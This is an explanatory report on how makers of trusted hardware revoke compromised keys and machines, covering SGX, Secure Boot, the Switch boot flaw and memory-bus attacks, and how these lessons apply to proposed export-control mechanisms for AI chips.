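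It is also unclear how much a stricter policy would have protected the films. In the comments on *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (Brinkmann, 2022), several readers recommended a program that copied these discs without using SGX. Comments are weak evidence, but if they are right, refusing outdated machines would have hurt paying customers without doing much to stop piracy.

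Van Schaik and colleagues proposed a compromise in which CyberLink would divide its customers into small groups and give each group different device keys. If a copied film appeared online, tracing would show which group's keys had produced it, and AACS LA could revoke only those. With a million customers in a thousand groups, for example, a revocation would affect about a thousand people, who could then download new keys. The attacker could also download new keys if the server still accepted his machine. Each time he did, somebody would have to trace him again, and the films released in the meantime would be exposed.

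### Secret Network shut out new machines

Secret Network, the second system in the study, could be stricter. It is a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers, called nodes, keep and check together. Most blockchains let anyone read every transaction, but Secret Network encrypts transactions so that only the SGX enclaves on its nodes can decrypt them. Every enclave holds the same secret, called the consensus seed, from which it calculates the decryption keys. By October 2022, the network's tokens were worth about $150 million in total, and it had never changed the seed.

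Any new node that passed attestation received the seed. A node needed a deposit of about $35,100 to help decide which transactions went into the record, but Genkin and Garman's 2023 talk, *SGX.Fail*, put the cost of a node that only read the encrypted data at less than a dollar. The network's designers admitted these read-only nodes because services such as transaction search pages depend on them.

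The network was vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, the 2022 flaw that exposed attestation keys, though its users thought they were safe. The documentation required a type of server that no one had yet shown to be vulnerable, but the network also admitted ordinary PCs, and some of the servers were vulnerable too. The researchers bought one, joined the network and extracted the seed.

Anyone with the seed could read users' balances and every private transaction since the network began. The seed did not let them steal funds or alter the record, although a digital item containing a secret access code could be at risk. The researchers decrypted only their own transactions to protect other users.

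Researchers warned Secret Network's developers of a processor flaw on 1 October 2022. On 4 October the developers stopped registering new nodes by revoking their own key for Intel's attestation service. No new machine, safe or not, could then get a valid attestation, but existing nodes kept running and ordinary users lost nothing. On 2 November the developers began to readmit processor types without the flaw. They identified these by a group number in the attestation, which depends on the processor type and its microcode. Intel doesn't publish what the numbers mean, so the developers needed its help to interpret them.

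The developers acted within three days of the warning, but by then the flaw had been public for 56 days. Any vulnerable node that had joined before the freeze already had the seed on its disk, and its owner could extract the seed at any time later. According to SGX.Fail, the developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. That figure excludes anyone who deliberately avoided leaving a trace on the network. The developers therefore also had to replace the seed, which the network's design made difficult. They planned to move to a new chain with a new seed, but the move could protect only later transactions.

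Genkin and Garman thought part of the problem was that Intel's attestation service treated all its customers alike. But Intel could have served both strict and lenient companies by marking machines as out of date early. A strict company cannot easily refuse a machine that Intel still marks as trusted, while a lenient one can accept a machine marked as out of date, as CyberLink did, if it has written its software to tolerate the warning.

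### Intel drops SGX from consumer processors

CyberLink's customers lost Ultra HD playback anyway, because of a hardware change rather than a revocation. Intel removed SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th generation of its Core line. An Intel support page confirms that those processors cannot play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. In 2021, a CyberLink forum moderator, posting as PowerDVD Moderator, explained that the license for player programs required hardware-enforced protection and that SGX was the only kind available. CyberLink therefore could not just move the keys into ordinary software.

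Owners of older PCs were affected too, because new Intel drivers or a new version of Windows could remove support for SGX. CyberLink's *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* advised them to keep their 7th- to 10th-generation processors and to check before installing new drivers or a new version of Windows. Tom's Hardware's *Alder Lake Systems Can't Play UHD Blu-rays* reported that CyberLink also recommended staying on Windows 10, which Microsoft was due to stop supporting after October 2025. Customers therefore had to forgo updates to keep a security feature.

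CyberLink ended Ultra HD playback in PowerDVD 20, 21 and 22 and in the subscription version in November 2023, according to the list of support articles on its website. BijouMan (2023), a member of a Blu-ray forum, reposted what appears to be the company's notice, which called this "a tough decision" and said online authentication would end too. As of April 2025, according to the same list, Ultra HD playback is no longer possible on any Windows PC.

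On 2 April 2025 Intel closed the attestation service for EPID, the older form of SGX attestation, which consumer machines used. It said that many products that relied on the service were no longer supported and that newer ones used the certificate-based form. PowerDVD needed attestation to download its keys, so the closure may well be why playback ended that month, but neither company has publicly linked the two.

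CyberLink had accepted insecure machines for years so that its customers could keep watching films, but those customers lost the feature anyway. Intel's recovery procedure worked only as long as Intel found it worthwhile to keep making processors with SGX and running the supporting servers. The studios had little reason to object, because standalone players and games consoles could still play the discs.

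### A list that could fill up

UEFI Secure Boot has the same dilemma on a much larger scale. UEFI is the standard for the firmware that starts a PC, maintained by an industry body called the UEFI Forum. When Secure Boot is on, the firmware checks the signature of each boot program, the software that loads the operating system, before running it. This blocks malicious software that would otherwise take control before Windows or Linux starts.

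The firmware has a list of certificates it accepts and a list, called dbx, of what it forbids. A dbx entry can block a single program by its fingerprint, or everything signed under a particular certificate. If the two lists conflict, dbx takes precedence. AACS can put megabytes of revocation data on a disc, but dbx has to fit in a small memory chip on the motherboard, which typically has about 32 kilobytes for the list.

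In July 2020 the security firm Eclypsium announced BootHole, a flaw in GRUB 2, the program that starts most Linux systems. Someone with administrator rights could use the flaw to run their own code during startup despite Secure Boot. It also affected PCs that had only ever run Windows, because most PCs accept Linux boot programs that Microsoft has approved, and an attacker could install a flawed copy of GRUB. The old copies therefore had to be revoked, in addition to fixing GRUB itself.

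The revocation took 150 fingerprints and three certificates on ordinary PCs. Each fingerprint takes 48 bytes, so the 150 came to about 7 kilobytes, and the certificates brought the total to about 10. The developers of shim, a small program that Microsoft signs so that Linux can start under Secure Boot, calculated that this had used roughly a third of the space available for the revocation list. With earlier entries, the list could reach almost 15 kilobytes. Two more revocations of the same size would have exceeded the available space.

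The shim developers responded with Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which revokes by version instead of by fingerprint. Each boot program carries its component's name and a generation number, and the PC stores the lowest generation it will accept. If the minimum for GRUB rises from 3 to 4, shim refuses every copy of generation 3 or below, whichever Linux distributor built it, so one short line can replace 150 fingerprints. But shim makes this check, not the firmware, so copies of shim that predate SBAT still had to go on the old list.

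SBAT saved space, but it could still lock out legitimate users. In August 2024, Microsoft used a Windows update to raise the minimum SBAT generation so that PCs would refuse old, vulnerable Linux boot programs. Microsoft meant to exempt PCs with both Linux and Windows installed, but its check missed some of them, and Linux no longer started on those PCs. Many owners had to turn off Secure Boot to start Linux again, which left them less protected than before the update. Microsoft removed the change from the following month's updates.

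### BlackLotus and the fear of dead PCs

Microsoft was far more cautious with Windows itself. In March 2023 the security firm ESET published an analysis of BlackLotus, malicious software that could get past Secure Boot on a fully updated Windows 11 PC. BlackLotus exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022, but Microsoft had not revoked the old boot programs. Their signatures were still valid, so BlackLotus could install a flawed copy. A version counter prevents this kind of rollback.

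In May 2023 Microsoft fixed a related flaw and released the means to revoke the old boot programs, but left revocation off by default because of risks it described in its guidance to administrators. A PC that blocks the old boot program before it has a new one will not start. Older installation discs, recovery drives and full backups also contain the old boot program, so they would stop working, and the owner might find out only after the PC had failed. As long as Secure Boot stays on, nobody can undo the revocation, even by erasing the disk.

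Microsoft therefore split the change into steps:

1. Windows adds a new certificate, issued in 2023, to the list that the firmware accepts.
2. It installs a boot program signed under the new certificate.
3. It adds the old certificate, from 2011, to the forbidden list. This blocks all the old Windows boot programs with a single entry.
4. It raises a minimum version number in the firmware, so that later flaws in the new boot programs won't require another certificate.

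If the first two steps fail, the PC can still start with the old boot program, but the third step is the dangerous one. Microsoft released improved versions of the procedure in July 2023, April 2024 and July 2024 and left administrators to test them on their own machines. It said that it would not make the revocation compulsory before January 2026, four years after the first fix, and would give at least six months' notice. Until then, an attacker could still use the old boot programs on any PC whose owner had not opted in.

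Microsoft delayed because it worried that PCs and recovery discs would stop working, and it could not test every combination of firmware and hardware that its customers owned. Lack of space cannot explain the delay, since one certificate takes up very little of the revocation list. Microsoft had seen such a fix go wrong in 2020, when Red Hat's corrected boot programs for BootHole left some Red Hat customers' servers unable to start, before anyone had revoked the old programs.

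### Certificates that run out

Three of the Microsoft certificates that Secure Boot has relied on date from 2011. Two had expiry dates in June 2026. One authorises changes to the permitted and forbidden lists, and the other covers boot programs from companies other than Microsoft. The third, which covers Windows boot programs, expires in October 2026 and is the certificate that the BlackLotus procedure puts on the forbidden list.

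On most PCs, a certificate is not automatically revoked when it expires. Firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a boot program, partly because the PC's clock may be wrong. Microsoft told customers in advance that a PC without the new certificates would continue to start and to install ordinary Windows updates, but would stop receiving fixes for the boot program and new entries for the forbidden list. The PC would become steadily easier to attack, probably without the owner noticing.

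An expiry date therefore doesn't force anyone to choose, on a particular day, between keeping customers' machines running and keeping them secure. A date that stopped PCs from starting would have made owners update, but it would also have disabled the machines of owners who had done nothing wrong, including some in hospitals and factories that rarely change their systems.

Replacing the certificates also depends on the PC makers. Windows can add most of the new ones itself, because Microsoft's older key authorises the change. But the firmware will accept a replacement for that older key only if the PC's manufacturer has signed it. Microsoft asked manufacturers to supply these signatures and planned to send out the new certificates in stages, starting with models where its data suggested the change would succeed. If a manufacturer has gone out of business or no longer supports a model, the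 owner may have no simple way to get the new key.

### Who pays for a refusal?

Secret Network's developers could enforce quickly because the people they refused had not yet joined. CyberLink would have had to refuse paying customers, and Microsoft risked disabling PCs that people needed for work. In each case, whoever decided on the revocation weighed its own losses, which could be quite different from everyone else's. CyberLink would have lost sales by being strict, while the films at risk belonged to the studios, so its leniency isn't surprising. AACS LA, which film studios had helped to found, was stricter with WinDVD in 2007.

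The number of people cut off matters too, but a designer can reduce it. Smaller key groups would have cut off fewer PowerDVD users, and Secret Network reduced the number by readmitting safe processor types before Intel had finished its recovery. A shortage of space is even easier to fix if somebody notices it in time, as the shim developers did.

The risk of disabling a machine is harder to eliminate through design. A customer with a revoked player can still watch old films and download an update later, but a PC that blocks its own boot program may be unable to download anything, so someone has to repair it in person. Microsoft could have accepted a small failure rate for an ordinary update, but if a revocation sent to a hundred million PCs stops one in a thousand from starting, a hundred thousand will need such repairs.

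## Which flaws can no update repair?

Intel and Microsoft could write fixes for the flaws described so far, but had trouble getting those fixes onto people's machines without breaking anything. Other flaws are in parts of a chip that nobody can change after it leaves the factory.

### Code, keys and wiring

A chip needs instructions to follow when it powers on, before it has loaded any firmware. The manufacturer builds this start-up code into read-only memory, which is part of the circuitry. The start-up code checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which then checks the next. An owner who could rewrite the start-up code could remove the first check, so designers make it impossible for anyone, including themselves, to rewrite it.

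Chips often store their permanent keys in fuses, tiny links that the factory irreversibly burns to record ones and zeros. For example, Intel's server processors make the key that encrypts their memory from a random number in the fuses and a second value that changes at each restart, according to Intel (2026). Restarting the processor changes the memory key, but the number in the fuses stays the same for the life of the chip.

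The connection between a server's processor and its memory is just as permanent. Data leaves the processor through metal contacts and crosses the circuit board to separate memory modules. A circuit inside the processor encrypts the data before it leaves, but anyone who can open the case can reach the contacts.

A flaw in the root of trust is especially hard to repair because the root of trust checks the repair. Suppose a chip's maker releases firmware version 6, which enforces a stricter rule. An owner who can run their own code before the chip checks any signatures can skip the check and start a copy of version 6 with the rule removed. Rollback protection doesn't help, because the owner can skip that check too.

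### The Nintendo Switch

In April 2018 the security researcher Kate Temkin disclosed a flaw of this kind in the Tegra X1, the Nvidia chip in Nintendo's Switch games console. The Register called it an "unpatchable blunder" in *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018). A programming error in the start-up code's recovery mode, which loads software through the USB port, let owners run their own code before the chip had locked anything down. Temkin wrote in *Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018) that the flaw compromised the entire root of trust and exposed the secrets in the fuses. She believed it affected every Tegra chip released before the Tegra X2.

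Nvidia confirmed in a security notice that someone with physical access to an older Tegra chip could bypass its start-up checks. Nintendo had not commented when SiliconANGLE (2018) reported the flaw on 24 April. Nintendo reported that it had sold 17.79 million Switches by the end of March.

Nvidia had left itself a way to correct the start-up code by having the factory store small patches in a set of fuses. But burning another fuse, which puts the chip into its production state, blocks access to the patch fuses, presumably so that owners cannot install their own patches. The patch fuses were therefore already unusable by the time a customer bought a Switch. Temkin proposed no solution for consoles already sold, and suggested only that consumers should know about the flaw so they could move to other devices where possible.

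Some recovery-mode flaws can be repaired. heise online's *AI platforms* describes a later flaw in Nvidia's Jetson and IGX Orin computers, where exploiting it also required physical access. Nvidia fixed it with a download because the error was in UEFI firmware, which can be updated.

Temkin recommended a factory patch for new consoles and hoped the chip's successor would include corrected start-up code. Hobbyists who examined later consoles found that Switches made from about mid-2018 had the patch, and that the revised model of August 2019 used a newer version of the chip without the flaw. Nintendo advertised that model for its longer battery life, so the evidence about its security comes from the hobbyists. Neither revision fixed the consoles people already owned.

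Nintendo still controlled its online service. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) noted that Nintendo might be able to detect hacked consoles and lock them out, and the company began banning them that year. A banned console could still play games offline, including pirated ones. Nintendo also had to detect the hack before it could ban a console, and it relied partly on information reported by the console, which the owner could alter.

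### Watching the memory

In September and October 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks on the connection between processor and memory. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are comparable technologies for protecting whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Made public | Memory | Protection defeated | Cost of equipment |
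|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the encrypted data. They work because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value under a given key. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address. An observer sees one of two encrypted values, and once he learns which one stands for "yes", he can read every later answer without decrypting it. The researchers recovered secret keys by applying the same principle to many small pieces of data.

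SGX on PCs did not have this weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that when Intel moved SGX to servers, it changed the encryption to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The change also removed the protection against someone altering data in memory or restoring an old copy. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption circuit with new microcode.

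Battering RAM is a more active attack that misdirects the processor's memory requests, which lets an attacker read and change protected data. Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for BadRAM, a related attack that the same researchers published in 2024. KU Leuven, the university where some of them work, says the new attack shows the underlying hardware is still exposed.

Earlier researchers had put the cost of watching a memory connection at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. The attack takes three minutes according to the account quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, but about fifteen according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post. The attacker also has to control the operating system, which a server's owner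 already does.

### Forged statements about GPUs

Chuang and colleagues took Intel servers with every available fix and extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation key. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any statement about any program running on any computer. In one test, a forged statement with nonsensical software measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level.

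The researchers also claim to have defeated attestation for Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which protects work on a graphics processor (GPU). They took a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, while their workload ran without protection. They do not claim to have extracted a key from a GPU. A customer relies on the main processor's attestation to show that the GPU and the program belong together. Once the researchers could forge that attestation, the GPU's genuine signature proved only that a genuine GPU existed somewhere. They demonstrated this on two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model.

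Better protection for the attestation keys would not have been enough. Chuang and colleagues obtained the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain whose shared secret researchers had already extracted in 2022. They did this without forging an attestation, by reading another key directly from an enclave. They also recovered signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from hostile software, but it does not hide the signals on the circuit board.

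### Outside the threat model

Intel and AMD did not treat any of this as a flaw to repair. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) points out that the threat models for this technology, which list the attacks a product should withstand, have always excluded physical attacks.

Intel responded to the two DDR4 attacks by citing its 2021 paper. The server encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and does not protect against altered or replayed data, so Intel did not plan to register the attacks as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) extends this position to newer processors, namely the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope.

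Nvidia's position is less clear. Chuang and colleagues name only Intel and AMD as treating the attacks as out of scope. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attacker could read data passing between GPUs in a mode that leaves those links unencrypted. The answer was yes, with the caveat that equipment for decoding Nvidia's proprietary links may be hard to obtain. A forum reply is weaker evidence than a company bulletin, and this one concerns a different connection.

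The exclusion makes sense for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly worries about hackers or other customers, but much less for a blockchain that lets strangers join with their own machines. A rule for AI chips has to hold against the chip's owner, who has the access that Intel and AMD exclude.

Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors have a mode that attaches a check value to each block of memory, so the processor can detect some tampering. Intel says this can help against attacks like Battering RAM. But in a technical paper updated in April 2026, Intel still rates the mode's protection of confidentiality against physical attacks as partial, and says it does not stop an attacker from replaying old data. Programmers can make observation harder by mixing fresh random values into secrets each time they write them to memory, but this takes extra storage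 and has to be done separately for each program.

### Revoking machines and vouching for owners

After a flaw like this, Intel can still revoke individual machines, because a forged statement carries the certificate of the machine whose key the attacker stole. One processor that seems to be running in dozens of places at once would be easy to spot, but an attacker who uses each stolen key sparingly would be much harder to find. After a revocation, he can also extract a key from another machine.

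A relying party can also accept only machines that it knows to be in safe hands. Intel is developing a standard way to do this, which Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, set out in a draft of July 2026. It works in three steps:

1. Each machine has an identity number, which also appears in its attestations.
2. A cloud company, or somebody vouching for it, signs a statement that the machine with this number belongs to that company.
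3. The relying party checks that the number in the statement matches the number in the attestation, and then decides whether it trusts the owner.

A key stolen from a server in somebody's garage would fail this test, because no trusted company has vouched for that server. If a trusted company discovers that a key was stolen from one of its own machines, it can reset the machine. The reset gives the machine a new number and makes the old endorsement useless to the thief.

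A platform ownership endorsement names a machine's owner but not its location, so the relying party has to assume that the owner still keeps the machine somewhere secure. The format also has no way to revoke an endorsement, so Bronk and colleagues require an expiry date and recommend a short validity period. Intel's tool sets five years by default, which is longer than the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for an AI chip. The tool is new, and its first release extracts identity numbers from machines, according to Benny_Intel in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*.

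An owner's signature is worthless if the owner might cheat. The draft allows someone else to sign, so an independent inspector could do it if the relying party trusts the inspector and the inspector knows where the machine is.

Measuring the delay of a chip's replies could show that a device holding its key is near a known server. But if the owner has extracted the key and put it in an ordinary computer, the chip itself could be somewhere else.

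Most networks that relied on attestation alone have since turned to lists of approved machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works for a company building a blockchain on this hardware, reports that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had other controls on who could join or added them afterwards. Secret Network now automatically admits machines in Microsoft's cloud, because Microsoft signs for them, but other machines must be on a list or be approved by a vote.

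Flashbots, which runs BuilderNet, a system for assembling Ethereum transactions, said it did not need to change anything because the attacks fell within its existing threat model. It also said the researchers had attacked a test copy in a laboratory, not the production system. This is consistent with the researchers' results. BuilderNet already restricted who could take part, so a forged attestation alone would not have let an attacker join the production system.

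### Inspection, seals and replacement

Witnesses can also inspect machines in person, as in a project called Proof of Cloud, where they confirm that a particular provider controls particular machines. This requires access to the site, trustworthy witnesses and a public record of their findings. In 2026 the public record could not yet be searched, and the witnesses had to check processors one by one. At ten minutes per check, a site with 100,000 processors would take one person about eight years of working time.

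A visit also shows only the state of a machine on that day. An owner who needs fifteen minutes to tamper with a server can wait until the inspectors have left. A large data centre's guards and cameras make tampering difficult for an outsider or a single employee, but the owner controls them. To guard against the owner, inspectors would need their own cameras or sensors, or some way to detect that a machine had been opened between visits.

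Tamper-evident seals could show whether someone has opened a machine's memory slots. The seal would have to cover the slots, be hard to copy or reattach, and have a unique mark that an inspector can compare with a record. Memory modules fail and need replacing, so somebody would also have to supervise repairs and fit new seals. An inspector who found a broken seal would know which machine's certificate to revoke, but by then the owner may have used the machine's key to forge attestations for months.

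Nvidia's data-centre GPUs would be harder to attack with this kind of interposer, because their main memory is in the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer. But the server's main processor normally still uses memory on the circuit board, and Chuang and colleagues needed to defeat only that processor to pass off a GPU's attestation as their own.

Only new hardware can repair these flaws completely, and a newer model may still have them. Someone who replaced a DDR4 server with a DDR5 one after WireTap became public would have been exposed again four weeks later. The replacement needs memory encryption that produces different output each time the same data is written and detects when old data has been substituted for current data. Chuang and colleagues think providing this for a terabyte of memory will take further research. Relying parties would then have to reject the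 old processors, or an attacker could keep one and continue to forge statements with it.

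## Which parts of an AI chip rule could be replaced after sale?

Every chip rule depends partly on circuits that nobody can change, but its designers can choose how much else to build into circuits and how much to leave to firmware, keys or licenses, which can be replaced later. Four proposals from 2024 and 2025 divide these parts differently: a security module that rejects outdated firmware, licensing through firmware alone, off-switches in the chip's own wiring, and a separate processor whose rules several governments could amend together. All four go well beyond the features of current chips and the bill before the US Congress.

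### Current chips and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already documents some of the features that these designs need. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) quotes Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, a data-centre GPU. According to the brief, a security component checks the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU start, and supports rollback protection and key revocation. Key revocation presumably lets Nvidia make the component reject a firmware-signing key it used to accept. The number of spare keys would limit how often Nvidia could do this, but the quoted passage doesn't give that number. The passage also describes only the H100 NVL, so it isn't evidence about the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

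Nvidia also has software, Fleet Intelligence, that can track its processors for US government audits. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the requirement as covering "certain" foreign cloud providers. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that an industry group including Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Neither article mentions any power to stop a chip that has moved. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) warns that an extracted chip key can also defeat location checks.

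The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, and by November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had not endorsed it by then. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final defence bill, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. Congress had yet to pass that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

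The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that the department would study further safeguards. None of these reports mentions a duty to update the mechanism after sale, or a way to replace its keys. On these accounts, the Act doesn't settle who must repair the mechanism, though the department might add such duties in its own rules.

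### A module that refuses old firmware

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposes a security module that would track chips and stop any with outdated firmware. The module could also require each chip to have its own operating license, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew from time to time.

The module would remove the delay that weakened Intel's recoveries, because an owner could not keep a chip running on flawed firmware. It would also expose AI companies to the kind of cutoff that Microsoft was afraid to impose on PC owners. If the maker ships a faulty update, or ships a good one late, the module could stop a whole data centre even if its operator has broken no rule.

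The maker could change the rule by signing new firmware, and whoever issues the licenses could change the terms for getting one. The report's executive summary doesn't specify where the module would keep the key that checks licenses, which matters because an update can replace a key in the module's firmware but not one in its circuits. The summary also offers no remedy for a stolen signing key. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate hardware security, and suggests putting simpler licenses in the firmware of exported chips in the meantime.

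### Licenses in firmware

Petrie worked out such a license in detail. It is a small signed file that names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles, the steps in which a chip does its work. The firmware would handle it as follows:

1. After the start-up checks, the chip looks for a license.
2. It checks that the license names this chip, has a higher number than any license it has used before, and carries the regulator's signature.
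3. It permanently records the license number and adds the cycles to a meter.
4. It counts the meter down as it works. At zero, it stops until the owner supplies another license.

Petrie's sample license allows $10^{15}$ cycles, or nearly six days of work for a chip that runs at two billion cycles per second.

If licenses expire, the regulator can revoke a single chip by not renewing its license, without sending anything to the chip. AACS and Secure Boot had to deliver a growing list of forbidden keys or programs to every device. However, honest owners must keep getting new licenses for as long as they use their chips.

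The firmware includes the regulator's public key, which it uses to check licenses. The chip's owner cannot replace the key because the chip's maker has signed the firmware. The maker can therefore change the key, the licensing rule and everything else in the firmware, while the regulator decides who receives licenses. Petrie thinks chipmakers should not decide who receives licenses, because refusing one could bring them bad publicity.

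Petrie proposes guarding against theft of the regulator's private key by requiring signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of them, such as two-thirds. Although Petrie does not discuss it, the maker could also replace a stolen key under this design by signing new firmware that contains a new one and raising the rollback counter.

But an owner who has the stolen key would not install the new firmware. The regulator could normally force the update by withholding licenses from anyone who had not installed it, but this owner can make his own licenses. New chips and the chips of honest owners would get the new key, and smuggled chips would keep the old one.

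A stolen firmware-signing key would be worse, because the thief could sign firmware that has no license check. Recovery would depend on features like the key revocation in Nvidia's brief. Petrie also warns that an employee could slip a weakness into firmware that the maker then signs. A maker can also remove its own restriction by accident. In 2021 Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, then released a test driver that removed the limit from one model.

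Petrie estimated that firmware licensing would take three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, and thought it could at best be deployed within a year, including on chips already sold. The owners of those chips would have to install the new firmware, though. A government could compel them to, or could make future chip purchases easier for owners whose chips attest that they have the new firmware and a raised rollback counter. Neither measure would have much effect on an owner who isn't supposed to have the chips.

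### How many licenses can a chip remember?

A chip must record which licenses it has used, or its owner could use the same one forever. Ordinary flash memory is not secure enough for this record, because the owner can often restore an earlier copy of its contents. Petrie suggests that the chip burn one spare fuse, or bit, for each license, and guesses that there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits.

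With monthly licenses, a supply of 100 would last a little over eight years, longer than most AI chips stay in use. It would last 100 days with daily licenses, and about 20 months with one license every six days, as in Petrie's sample.

Restarts can use up the bits faster, because a chip in this design loses the rest of its current license when it loses power. A chip with monthly licenses that has to restart once a week burns a fuse every week and uses up its 100 bits in less than two years. The regulator could save fuses by issuing longer licenses, but a smuggled chip would then run longer before it stopped. An owner could also stockpile licenses, so Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before they issue more.

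New chips could include more fuses. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calculates that 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licenses over five years. Five years is about 1,825 days, which leaves around 175 bits for restarts, or about three a month. Spare fuses on an existing chip do the same job, but the designer of a new chip can decide in advance how often the regulator will be able to refuse a license.

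The chip can also avoid counting by generating a large random number each time it needs a license. The regulator then signs a license for that number alone. The chip doesn't need to remember old licenses, because it is extremely unlikely to produce the same number again. This method uses no fuses, but the owner has to send a new request each time and cannot stockpile licenses.

### A key in the wiring

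The off-switches in Petrie's 2025 paper use random numbers in this way. An AI chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each responsible for a simple but necessary operation, such as addition or passing data. Each block starts with an allowance of zero, adds to it when it receives a valid license and subtracts from it as the chip works. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its operation. Anyone trying to use the chip without a license would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100.

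These blocks are much harder to defeat than firmware, but also much harder to repair. The public key that checks licenses is hardwired into the pattern that the factory prints onto the silicon. Petrie chose this over fuses so that nobody could set the wrong key after manufacture, by mistake or on purpose. The main design also has no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract. But even the regulator cannot change the key after manufacture, and no firmware update can correct an error in a block's circuits.

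Whoever holds the private key can still change which chips get licenses and how much work each license allows. A different kind of rule, such as a limit on how many chips can exchange data, would need other hardware or firmware.

Petrie proposes three precautions against the theft of a private key: several parties would have to cooperate to sign a license, they would keep their keys in specialised secure hardware, and different batches of chips would have different keys. Suppose a manufacturer splits a million chips into ten batches, each with its own hardwired key. If someone steals the private key for one batch, they can license all 100,000 of its chips for as long as the chips work. The other 900,000 are safe, but nobody can give the 100,000 a new key, so they are in the same position as all HDCP devices after the leak.

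A tenth of the chips may still be too many, because Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and one stolen key in this example exposes 100,000. To keep the loss below 10,000, the manufacturer would need more than a hundred batches. Each additional key requires a change to the masks, the stencils used to print the circuits, so smaller batches would raise the cost. Separate keys also help only if a thief cannot steal them all from the same place.

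The keys would also be used heavily. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licenses per block per day. That comes to two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. Unless one signature could cover many blocks, the signing system would have to run continuously, which would make it harder to lock the keys away or have several parties approve each use.

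Losing a key would be as serious as having it stolen. If someone destroyed every copy, the chips that depended on it would stop working permanently, since no other key can license them. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, which makes loss less likely but adds more copies to protect.

Using different kinds of block on the same chip could limit the damage from a stolen key or a broken algorithm. Petrie sketches one kind that uses no cryptography. The block shares 10,000 random bits with the licensing authority, and every license has to repeat 50 bits that the block chooses at random. After five years of roughly monthly licenses, up to half of the bits would have appeared in a license. Someone who had kept every license would need about a year of guessing to forge the next one. Nobody can replace the bits, so each legitimate license slightly weakens the protection.

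### Rules that several governments can amend

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are designed to put the rule in software. A guarantee processor, smaller and simpler than the AI chip, monitors the chip and can stop it. If someone tampers with the secure enclosure around both, it either shows signs of tampering or disables the chip. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) suggests rules such as limits on the total computation in a training run or the size of a dataset, or a requirement for an unexpired license. Because the guarantee processor runs general-purpose code, an update could replace any of these rules with another.

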